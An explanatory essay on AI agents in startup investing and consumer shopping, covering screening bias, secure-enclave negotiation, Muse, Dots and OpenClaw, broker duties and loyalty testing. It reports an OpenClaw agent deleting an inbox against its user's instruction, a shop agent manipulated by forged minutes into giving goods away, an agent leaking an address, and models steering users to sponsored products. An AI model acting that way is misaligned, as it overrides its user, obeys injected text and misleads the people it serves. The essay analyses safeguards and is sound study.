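Two funds were exceptions. One considers only deals that pass its model's screening. The other invests automatically, without a committee, but still depends on other investors' judgement, since it never leads a deal and judges founders by the record of their company's earlier investors.

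A screening model may also learn investors' mistakes. *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI* (2025) gave GPT-4 transcripts of 31 pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank* and compared its recommendations with the deals investors made. This comparison measures how well a model imitates investors, so a model could get a perfect score by copying their bias towards cheerful founders. Several of Hellmann and colleagues' interviewees worry that models trained on past deals will favour founders who resemble those already funded. Some funds hide founders' gender from their models or give less weight to elite universities.

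Even a fund that tests its screener for bias may not be able to rely on the result for long. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines 235,597 investment decisions by language models that read pitches of about 60 words. It argues that fairness audits expire because providers change the models behind their services.

Nobody seems to have followed AI-written pitches through AI screening and measured how the companies did, so the 95% and 90% in the example are invented. The real rates could be closer together or further apart.

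### Records and long interviews

If pitches become less informative, an investor's agent can look for better evidence. Hellmann and colleagues describe tools that calculate customer retention from raw sales records, check founders' claims against public and private sources, and look for signs of fraud. A partner wouldn't have time to do this for hundreds of companies.

Each independent check helps a great deal. In the example, 90 good companies and 90 weak ones pass the first check. A second check of the same quality would leave 81 good companies and 9 weak ones, raising the share of good companies from 50% to 90%. But if both checks rely on the same customer list and the founder invented it, the second adds nothing.

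An investor's agent could also question every founder for two hours. It could ask why customers left in March, or what the company would do if its main supplier doubled its prices. A weak founder can rehearse a one-minute video but would find it harder to prepare for 100 follow-up questions. However, the founder's agent could suggest answers during the interview, so the interview would partly test that agent. The investor could insist on meeting the founder in person without an agent, but agents were supposed to replace this kind of direct exchange.

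Long interviews also take up founders' time. A founder who approaches 20 investors would spend 40 hours answering questions, unless her agent could answer the routine ones.

Some funds already use AI to analyse how founders explain trade-offs and respond to objections, though the people interviewed described these signals as fragile. Several reject tools that judge emotion from faces or voices, partly because such tools would penalise less expressive founders. Hu and Ma's results support that decision, since the tools could give investors precise measurements of emotional cues that already mislead them.

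According to Hellmann and colleagues, some founders have also started to adapt to the screeners by adding words they think the systems screen for to their websites and profiles. Some investors regard this as resourceful and expect to spot weak companies in a later meeting, while others have added checks.

If weak companies learn to pass the records check 50% of the time instead of 10%, a company that passes has only a 17% chance of being good, since 90/(90 + 450) = 0.17. The best checks therefore use evidence that is hard to fake, such as payment records sent directly by the bank or a conversation with a paying customer. Founders can optimise for these checks too, but if they do it by keeping more customers, they also improve the company.

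### Inspecting a secret without keeping it

Some founders have good evidence that they don't dare to show investors. An inventor who explains her idea to an investor can't make him forget it, and he may use it without paying. But he won't pay for an idea he hasn't seen. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962.

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose a solution that depends on agents. The name combines NDA (non-disclosure agreement) with AI. Each side sends an agent into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed so that outsiders can't read what happens inside. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, the investor's agent evaluates it, and the two agents negotiate. If they agree, the system releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything, including what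 the investor's agent learned.

Suppose the invention is worth $100,000 with the investor's help and $40,000 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the inventor keeps it secret and gets $40,000, while the investor gets nothing. In the secure environment, their agents can safely make a deal that creates a surplus of $60,000. If the surplus is split equally, the inventor gets $70,000 and the investor gets $30,000. With an equal split, the inventor's share of the full value is always (1 + a)/2, where a is the fraction of that value the inventor could get alone (0.4 here).

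The inventor could instead prove single facts about the invention, as the patient in ARIA's plan does with the health record, but the investor then has to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and gets proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds using very little petrol, when the product is actually an elephant. An agent that can inspect the whole invention would notice the mismatch.

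The arrangement stays worthwhile for both sides even when the agents make fairly large mistakes about the price, because the investor can cap what his agent may spend and the inventor's agent can reject low offers.

The hardware isn't perfectly secure either, so the invention must be worth less than an attacker would risk by stealing it. Suppose one company runs the secure environment and, if it broke in, would have a 50% chance of being caught and losing $1 million. By the proposal's formula, inventions worth up to $1 million are safe. If three companies each hold part of the secret and would all have to cooperate to steal it, the limit rises to $21 million. This assumes that each has an independent 50% chance of being caught, which wouldn't be true if one flaw let them all break in unnoticed.

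The agents also have to recognise when they are safe. In the ARIA-funded paper *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested ten models as inventors' agents. Another model scored how much of the invention each agent revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
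| The environment is secure | 0.45 |
| It is secure, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
| It is secure, but the check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models became more careful when the check failed. But a successful check had, on average, almost no more effect than an unsupported claim, because the models reacted to it in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed much more (0.64, up from 0.24), while GPT-4o revealed much less.

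The secure environment didn't exist in this experiment, so the agents that revealed more did so because of a false claim. A dishonest investor could make the same claim. It would probably be safer to have ordinary software verify the environment first and give the agent the invention only if the check succeeds.

Deleting the record also has a downside. A founder rejected by the investor's agent can't find out whether it treated her unfairly, and the investor can't later study how a founder fooled his agent, for example with a prompt injection hidden in the technical documents.

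### Companies with nothing to check

Many young companies have no invention to protect and no sales records. Suppose two thirds of the 1,000 companies in the example, good and weak alike, are too new to have records. The check then passes 30 good companies and 30 weak ones. A company that passes still has a 50% chance of being good, so the check looks as reliable as before, but the investor now finds 30 of the 100 good companies instead of 90.

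A fund that looked only at the companies it chose wouldn't notice this loss. Hellmann and colleagues' interviewees recognise the risk, and some funds deliberately let more weak companies through to avoid rejecting unusual founders. People then have to judge more companies, using the pitches and meetings that the agents were supposed to improve on.

Investors could instead create evidence they can check by paying founders a small amount to build a prototype or find ten customers in a month, then investing more in those who succeed. AI agents would help with this work too, but they would also help the founder run the company, so using them well is part of what the investor wants to measure. A month's trial suits an app better than a new drug, which may take years to produce any results.

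### The personal meeting

The investors Hellmann and colleagues interviewed insist on meeting founders, especially at the earliest stage. They want to see how a founder handles uncomfortable questions, and they describe gut feeling as a way of combining experience with details that rarely appear in records. Hellmann and colleagues expect this judgement to become a fund's main advantage once every fund has similar AI. They cite research in which experienced investors did better using both intuition and analysis than using analysis alone.

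The interviewees have an interest in believing that their judgement is hard to replace. Hu and Ma's results give reason to doubt this, although a one-minute video is a poor substitute for several long conversations. Hu and Ma do cite evidence that recorded and in-person interviews lead to similar biases.

Investors and founders would have reasons to meet even if meetings were useless for predicting success. They may have to work together for years, through missed targets and perhaps the replacement of a founder. A founder with several offers also wants to know which investor would answer the phone in a crisis. So it may be sensible for an investor to prefer a founder she gets on with, even if that founder's company is no more likely to succeed.

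An agent acting as an adviser could limit the meeting's influence without replacing it. The investor could write down a judgement based on the verified facts, meet the founder, and then explain any change of mind. Some funds already do something similar, using AI to challenge first impressions and make partners explain why they still support a founder despite warning signs. The interviews don't show whether this leads to better investments, but recording the judgements could help a fund find out. After a few years, it could compare what its partners thought before and after meeting the founders with how the companies did.

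## Personal agents in use, and what would make them loyal

Millions of people now have an agent that can shop for them. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026, and more than 10 million people there and in Canada created a Muse agent in the first month and a half, according to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). OpenAI announced a rival, Dots, three weeks after Muse launched, in *Introducing dots*. OpenClaw, which came out in November 2025, is open-source software that people run on their own computers.

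| | Muse | Dots | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may do without asking | Browse, compare, fill in forms and prepare an order | Watch bills and prices, search, and work in connected apps, within limits the user picks | Anything the user's computer and accounts allow |
| When it has to ask | Before a purchase or an email | Before a purchase | When the user's instructions tell it to |
| What it works from | Past conversations and whatever the user connects, such as email or a bank account | ChatGPT's memory and connected apps | Ideally, the user's whole digital life |
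| What the user pays | Nothing, or $20 or $100 a month | A ChatGPT subscription, from $20 a month | Nothing for the software, but usually something for the model |

Muse and Dots act as delegates when they search, but only as advisers at the checkout, because the user must approve the purchase. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that every Muse purchase needs its own approval, even at a shop where the user has already connected an account and saved a card. One payment option is a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that Dots users review the items and the total, choose a card, and approve the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. Steele adds that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control, so this check may not last.

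The approval of an order also comes late, after Muse has decided which sellers to look at and what to tell them. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a separate program, Sentinel, that has to clear everything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user about sensitive actions. How well this works depends on what Sentinel classifies as sensitive.

It is less clear how many people use Dots. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots became available on the cheaper Plus plan only on December 2, and that personal users previously needed a plan starting at $100 a month. *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users by the end of September, but that figure is closer to an upper limit on the number of Dots users than an estimate. For OpenClaw,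 Krebs on Security (2026) reports that 1.5 million agents registered within a week on Moltbook, a forum for them, though one person can register many agents.

*Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Players in the chip-trading game were also reluctant to give up the final decision.

### Savings and failures that people have reported

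Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, asked Muse to clear out his old emails. Muse found that he had paid about $70 for a pair of dress shirts that the same store was now selling for less. Lindsey asked the store to match the lower price, but it refused. Muse then suggested how to word a request for a one-time courtesy exception, and he got $54.11 back. He told NPR that he "never would have thought of it." Muse also made phone calls that cancelled one of his subscriptions and got him a lower price on another, which saves him about $500 a year.

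Lindsey wrote to the store himself, with Muse only advising him, but Muse acted as his delegate when it made the calls. The refund also depended on the store being willing to make an exception. If a million agents asked for the same exception, the store would probably stop granting it or raise its prices to cover the cost.

Another Muse user told NPR that his agent gave his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without his permission. In Liu's simulated negotiations, an agent also gave away its user's address. Approving each purchase doesn't prevent this, because the agent can disclose an address before anyone pays.

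Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox anyway and kept going despite the messages she sent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer to stop it. Her instruction was only text that the model was supposed to follow. A separate program that blocked deletions would have worked whether or not the model followed her instruction.

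The best-documented failure involves a selling agent. Anthropic's agent Claudius ran a small shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists could message it. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts that they twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of its AI supervisor. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

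This was a hard test because dozens of people could keep trying and only one had to succeed. A private seller's agent might face the same problem if it negotiated with every stranger who answered a listing. The forged minutes worked much like the planted instructions in Liu's tests. A minimum price enforced by ordinary software would have prevented the giveaway.

*An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) mentions a viral video in which someone asks an assistant to negotiate the price of a loaf of bread down to $5 and ends up with a $400 loaf. This is much weaker evidence, because people share videos like this for being funny, and some of them are jokes.

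### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

These cases don't show how often agents help or harm their users. If one Muse agent in a thousand had given away an address, 10,000 people would have been affected, and almost none of them would have talked to a journalist. NPR's single case is consistent with that rate, but also with a far lower one. Lindsey's case may be unusual too, since he enjoys trying new technology and reporters look for people with a story.

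Most of the available figures don't measure how much people use personal agents. NPR cites DataDome, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, which found that agents' visits to retailers grew 47% on Black Friday while human visits grew 28%. These figures count visits, whether or not they led to a purchase. If agents had made 1% of all visits before, their share would have risen to about 1.15%.

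On an earnings call in April, Walmart's chief executive said that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. Owens and Law treat that 35% as the least that agents will extract from shoppers. But someone planning a barbecue for 20 people has more reason to ask for help than someone buying milk, so Sparky probably didn't cause all of the difference. Walmart could measure Sparky's effect by offering it to a random half of its customers.

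In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic says there is no rigorous, standard way to compare agents on how well they resist prompt injection or how reliably they raise doubts with the user. Each company tests its own agents by its own methods, and nobody outside the company verifies the results.

### Advertising, commissions and the company's own shop

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, but it says Muse contains no advertisements and doesn't share conversations or stored data with its advertising systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, points out that the system itself doesn't enforce this policy. Meta could change it, and users couldn't easily check whether Meta was following it. Meta has also promised a version that encrypts the user's data with a key only the user holds. That would make the promise about advertising much more credible,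 although it wouldn't show whose interests the agent served when it chose a product.

Commissions affect the choice more directly. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Zuckerberg expects more revenue per user from Muse than from Meta's apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026).

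At a 5% fee, Meta would earn $5.50 if Muse's user bought a $110 bicycle, $4 if she bought an $80 one, and nothing if Muse told her that her old bicycle only needed new brake pads. Meta would therefore gain more from her buying a bicycle at all than from her choosing the more expensive one, and a uniform fee doesn't remove that conflict of interest. Fees that varied between shops would add another, because Meta would earn $8 from a shop that paid 10% on the $80 bicycle and might earn nothing from a private seller.

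Aguirre and colleagues wanted revenue like Muse's subscriptions, but they warned against fees like the one planned for shops. Charging shops would leave the company with a conflict of interest, even if users also paid.

Models respond to such incentives in tests. Owens and Law describe a study by researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton in which most of the recommendations favoured more expensive sponsored products, sometimes at double the price of an identical alternative. The models also failed to disclose paid placements and recommended payday loans. The study shows how models can behave when a company has something to gain, but it does not show that Muse or Dots behaves this way.

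The conflict is more obvious with a shop's own assistant, such as Walmart's Sparky, and most shoppers presumably realise that it works for the shop. It is less clear when a general assistant's maker also runs a marketplace. Meta makes Muse and owns Facebook Marketplace, where Muse can deal for its users. If a buyer and a seller both used Muse, Meta would run the market and both agents. Separate virtual machines keep the agents from reading each other's data, but the same company decides how hard each of them bargains. Owens and Law note that a human estate agent can't represent both sides of a sale, because the seller wants the highest price and the buyer wants the lowest.

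In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers who influence an agent as well as its user. They think the user may never find out about this influence, and that the agent can also change what the user wants.

Muse makes unprompted suggestions. In Meta's publicity, Muse mentions that Halloween is coming and offers to order costumes. A user who says yes may get exactly the costumes she asked for at a good price, but she might not have bought any without the suggestion. An auditor who compared her purchases with her instructions would find nothing wrong. Unprompted suggestions can also help people. NPR mentions agents that advise users to skip a morning latte to stay within a budget. The costume suggestion brings in a commission and the latte suggestion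 doesn't, so it would be useful to know how often an agent makes each kind of suggestion.

### Amazon and Perplexity

An agent can't find the best offer if shops block it. The main legal dispute so far is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site in March 2026.

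The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban in August. It considered Amazon unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity's tool broke computer-hacking law by accessing Amazon's servers (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It also said that a ban would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

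Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10, the court left the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The ruling settled only whether to ban the agent during the lawsuit, which was still under way in August according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

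Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers keep agents out. That conclusion goes further than the ruling, which was preliminary and addressed only one kind of claim. Amazon could still win on other grounds, and a court's refusal to ban an agent doesn't require any shop to serve it. The reasoning may also fit Muse and Dots less well. Comet is a browser on the user's own device, while Muse and Dots work from computers that their makers provide, so a court might find it harder to say that only the user is visiting the shop when they are used.

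Retailers have understandable reasons to block agents. A faulty agent can place wrong orders that the shop has to refund. Stocker and Lehr explain that a shop that sells advertising space also loses money when software does the browsing, because advertisers pay for human attention. A buyer benefits when her agent ignores those advertisements, so the shop may want to block the agent for the same reason she wants to use it.

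Agent makers can avoid these disputes by striking deals with shops. Meta names Currys, Marks & Spencer, Trainline and easyJet among its British partners. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI offers businesses tools and guidance for accepting agents' purchases. But if agents can shop only where their makers have a deal, small shops may be left out, and a partner could ask for favourable treatment in return for access.

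### A broker's duty

The law has long required human brokers to act in the client's interest and avoid conflicts of interest. Owens and Law propose extending these duties to AI agents, which they say don't have them now. An agent booking a flight would have to find the cheapest one that met the traveller's criteria, even if another airline paid the agent's maker a larger commission. The duty would have to fall on the maker, because software can't be sued or fined.

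Companies may object that nobody can specify loyal behaviour precisely or guarantee that a model will follow the specification. Owens and Law reply that companies shouldn't release an agent if they can't ensure good faith. That is a good answer for commissions, since a company knows who pays it and can refuse the money or disclose it. It is less convincing for honest mistakes, because even a careful human broker sometimes recommends the wrong house, and the law doesn't require brokers to be right every time.

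The duty would be hardest to enforce for small purchases. A buyer who overpays by $10 probably won't notice, and if she does, she won't hire a lawyer. Regulators would have to look for patterns across thousands of purchases. Owens and Law say regulators can already use laws against unfair and abusive practices, as well as rules that require companies to disclose paid endorsements. Those laws could cover hidden sponsorship without a new duty, but they probably wouldn't cover an agent that disclosed its commissions and still gave poor advice.

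### Paying for purchases the user didn't authorise

Suppose an agent buys a $900 phone when its user asked it only to compare prices. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. It also protects people against unauthorised transfers from their bank accounts, but generally not when the customer gave someone the means of access and hasn't told the bank to stop that person's transfers. Congress wrote these rules long before AI agents existed, and it isn't settled how they apply to software the customer connected herself.

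Under Wells Fargo's terms of service, customers who give an agent their login details are solely responsible for whatever it does, according to NPR. A bank's terms can't remove rights that federal law guarantees, but they may discourage customers from complaining.

The agents' payment systems offer some protection. OpenAI says purchases through its wallet keep the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Link, the wallet that Muse can use, covers lost or damaged goods and some returns. That would help someone whose agent ordered the wrong shoe size, but it wouldn't help much with a nonrefundable flight booked for the wrong weekend.

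Fingerprint approval makes unauthorised purchases less likely, but it also gives the company good evidence that the user authorised whatever the agent showed her. If she missed a change in the delivery date, she may have to bear the loss even though the agent should have pointed it out.

A new law could make the agent's maker pay when a purchase falls outside the mandate. The maker can correct a fault for every user at once, so it is better placed to prevent the loss. Such a law would depend on a reliable record of the mandate, like the one Google's AP2 protocol creates. The law wouldn't compensate someone whose agent bargained badly but stayed within her limit.

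### Agents run by consumer groups

A consumer group could run an agent that takes no money from sellers. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* distinguishes agents that work for you from agents that work on you, and describes a personal advocate that would deal with companies on a consumer's behalf. Consumer Reports is helping to develop the "loyal agent" that Pentland describes, but most shoppers can't use one yet.

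The group could also combine what its members' agents learn. A buyer on her own can't judge whether $90 is a good price for a bicycle, but a group whose agents had bought 200 similar ones could tell her that most cost about $75. It could also notice that a shop was charging some members more than others and organise a complaint. Few of the other remedies give a user any idea of the deal she might have got.

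Money is the main difficulty. Muse is free for most of what people do with it, so a group that charges $10 a month would have to persuade people to pay for loyalty they can't see. If it took commissions instead, it would have the same conflict of interest as Meta. The group would also probably rent its model from a large AI company and be unable to inspect how the model was trained. Shops that make deals with Meta might not bother to make them with a small non-profit. Pooling purchases would mean storing a lot of sensitive information in one place.

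### Limiting what the agent knows and says

Krebs on Security explains the "lethal trifecta" that the programmer Simon Willison warns of: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and the ability to send messages out. An attacker can steal the data from an agent that has all three. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

A bargaining agent needs all of them, because it has to know the buyer's limit, read the seller's messages and reply. Its developers can only reduce the private information that an attacker could steal. For example, an agent could receive the buyer's address only after she approves the deal, which would have prevented the disclosure on Facebook Marketplace. Lindsey does something similar by keeping his bank correspondence in an email account that Muse can't read. Meta also lets users give Muse permission to read email but not send it.

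OpenClaw shows what can happen without such limits. A security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw servers whose owners had left the control page open to the internet. Anyone who found one of these pages could read the agent's passwords and months of private messages, and could change what the agent showed its owner.

Keeping information from the agent makes it worse at choosing. Muse couldn't have found Lindsey's refund without reading his email. An agent's questions can also reveal roughly what its user would pay, even when the agent doesn't state her budget, as Alavi and Nozari found. Users can consent only for themselves, but Krištopaitytė (2026) warns in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Muse may remember details about friends and relatives who never signed up.

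### Spending caps and approvals

A spending cap works best when the payment system enforces it, because a card limited to $100 will decline a $110 charge even if the agent is mistaken or influenced by a seller. Link's virtual card comes close, because it works only for the purchase the user has approved. A cap also has to cover total spending, since an agent with a limit of $50 per purchase can still spend $500 in ten purchases.

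An agent could pay the correct price for the wrong shoe size, an example GeekRadar mentions, and no spending cap would catch the mistake. The user has to notice it when she approves the order, but Anthropic has found that users sometimes tune out repeated approval requests. Its coding product lets them approve a whole plan instead. A shopper might similarly approve a plan to buy a used folding bicycle with working brakes for up to $80, and the agent would ask again only if it had to depart from that plan.

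The plan still has to cover the details that matter. Anthropic trains its models to pause when they are uncertain, and reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This seems sensible, but the figure doesn't show whether Claude pauses at the right moments, and an agent that doesn't realise it has misunderstood a request has no reason to ask.

### Time to cancel

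A delay gives the user a chance to change her mind after the seller's pressure has worn off. Britain and the European Union already give buyers 14 days to cancel most online purchases from businesses. The United States has a three-day cancellation rule for certain sales at the buyer's home or in temporary locations, but it doesn't cover online purchases.

Even the European rule excludes large categories of purchases that agents could make. It doesn't apply to a bicycle bought from a private seller, or to train and plane tickets. It would therefore cover a laptop from Currys but not a flight with easyJet, though both companies are British partners of Muse.

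A lawmaker could fill some of these gaps by making any purchase by an agent above, say, $500 cancellable for 24 hours. The user could reconsider, and her agent could use the time to check the seller's claims and compare prices. But someone selling the only bicycle of its kind loses a day if the buyer cancels, and would want a higher price or a deposit. Agents could also abuse the rule by reserving ten bicycles and cancelling nine. A small cancellation fee would discourage this, but also discourage some people from backing out of a bad deal.

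The delay helps only if the user looks at the deal again. If she delegated the purchase to save time, she may let the period run out without reading the report.

### Testing whether an agent is loyal

Stocker and Lehr conclude that governing agents will depend on measuring their misalignment and bargaining results. Consumer Reports expects that companies will have to prove their agents are loyal. An independent tester could start by checking whether commissions influence an agent, sending it the same request many times and changing only which product earns the agent's maker a commission.

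Suppose two bicycles are equally good and cost the same, and each gets half the recommendations when neither carries a commission. The tester sends 500 requests with a commission on the first bicycle and 500 without. If the first bicycle's share is 60% with the commission and 50% without, the ten-point difference is about three times what chance would typically produce, so it is good evidence of bias. A two-point difference would need nearly 10,000 requests to reach statistical significance. Software can easily send that many, but a company with 10 million users could profit from a bias much smaller than two points.

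A tester can't switch commissions on and off without the company's help. The tester could compare shops that pay commissions with shops that don't, but these may also differ in their prices, delivery times and websites. A regulator could demand access to the agent's instructions and the company's contracts with shops, which might reveal a bias more quickly than test purchases.

Test accounts also differ from real users' accounts. An agent that has read someone's email for two years may steer her in ways it wouldn't try on a new account. As with audits of pitch screeners, results can become outdated when a company updates its model, and a company might also train its agent to recognise tests. Testers could partly address these problems by examining the real recommendations that volunteers' agents make, repeating the tests after each update and keeping the timing secret.

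The hardest agent to test is one that changes what its user wants. Testers would have to spend months comparing people who had the agent with similar people who didn't, to see whether the first group started buying more and whether they were glad they did. Companies could run this experiment easily, because they already release new features to some users before others. An outside group would need the company's cooperation or a large budget.
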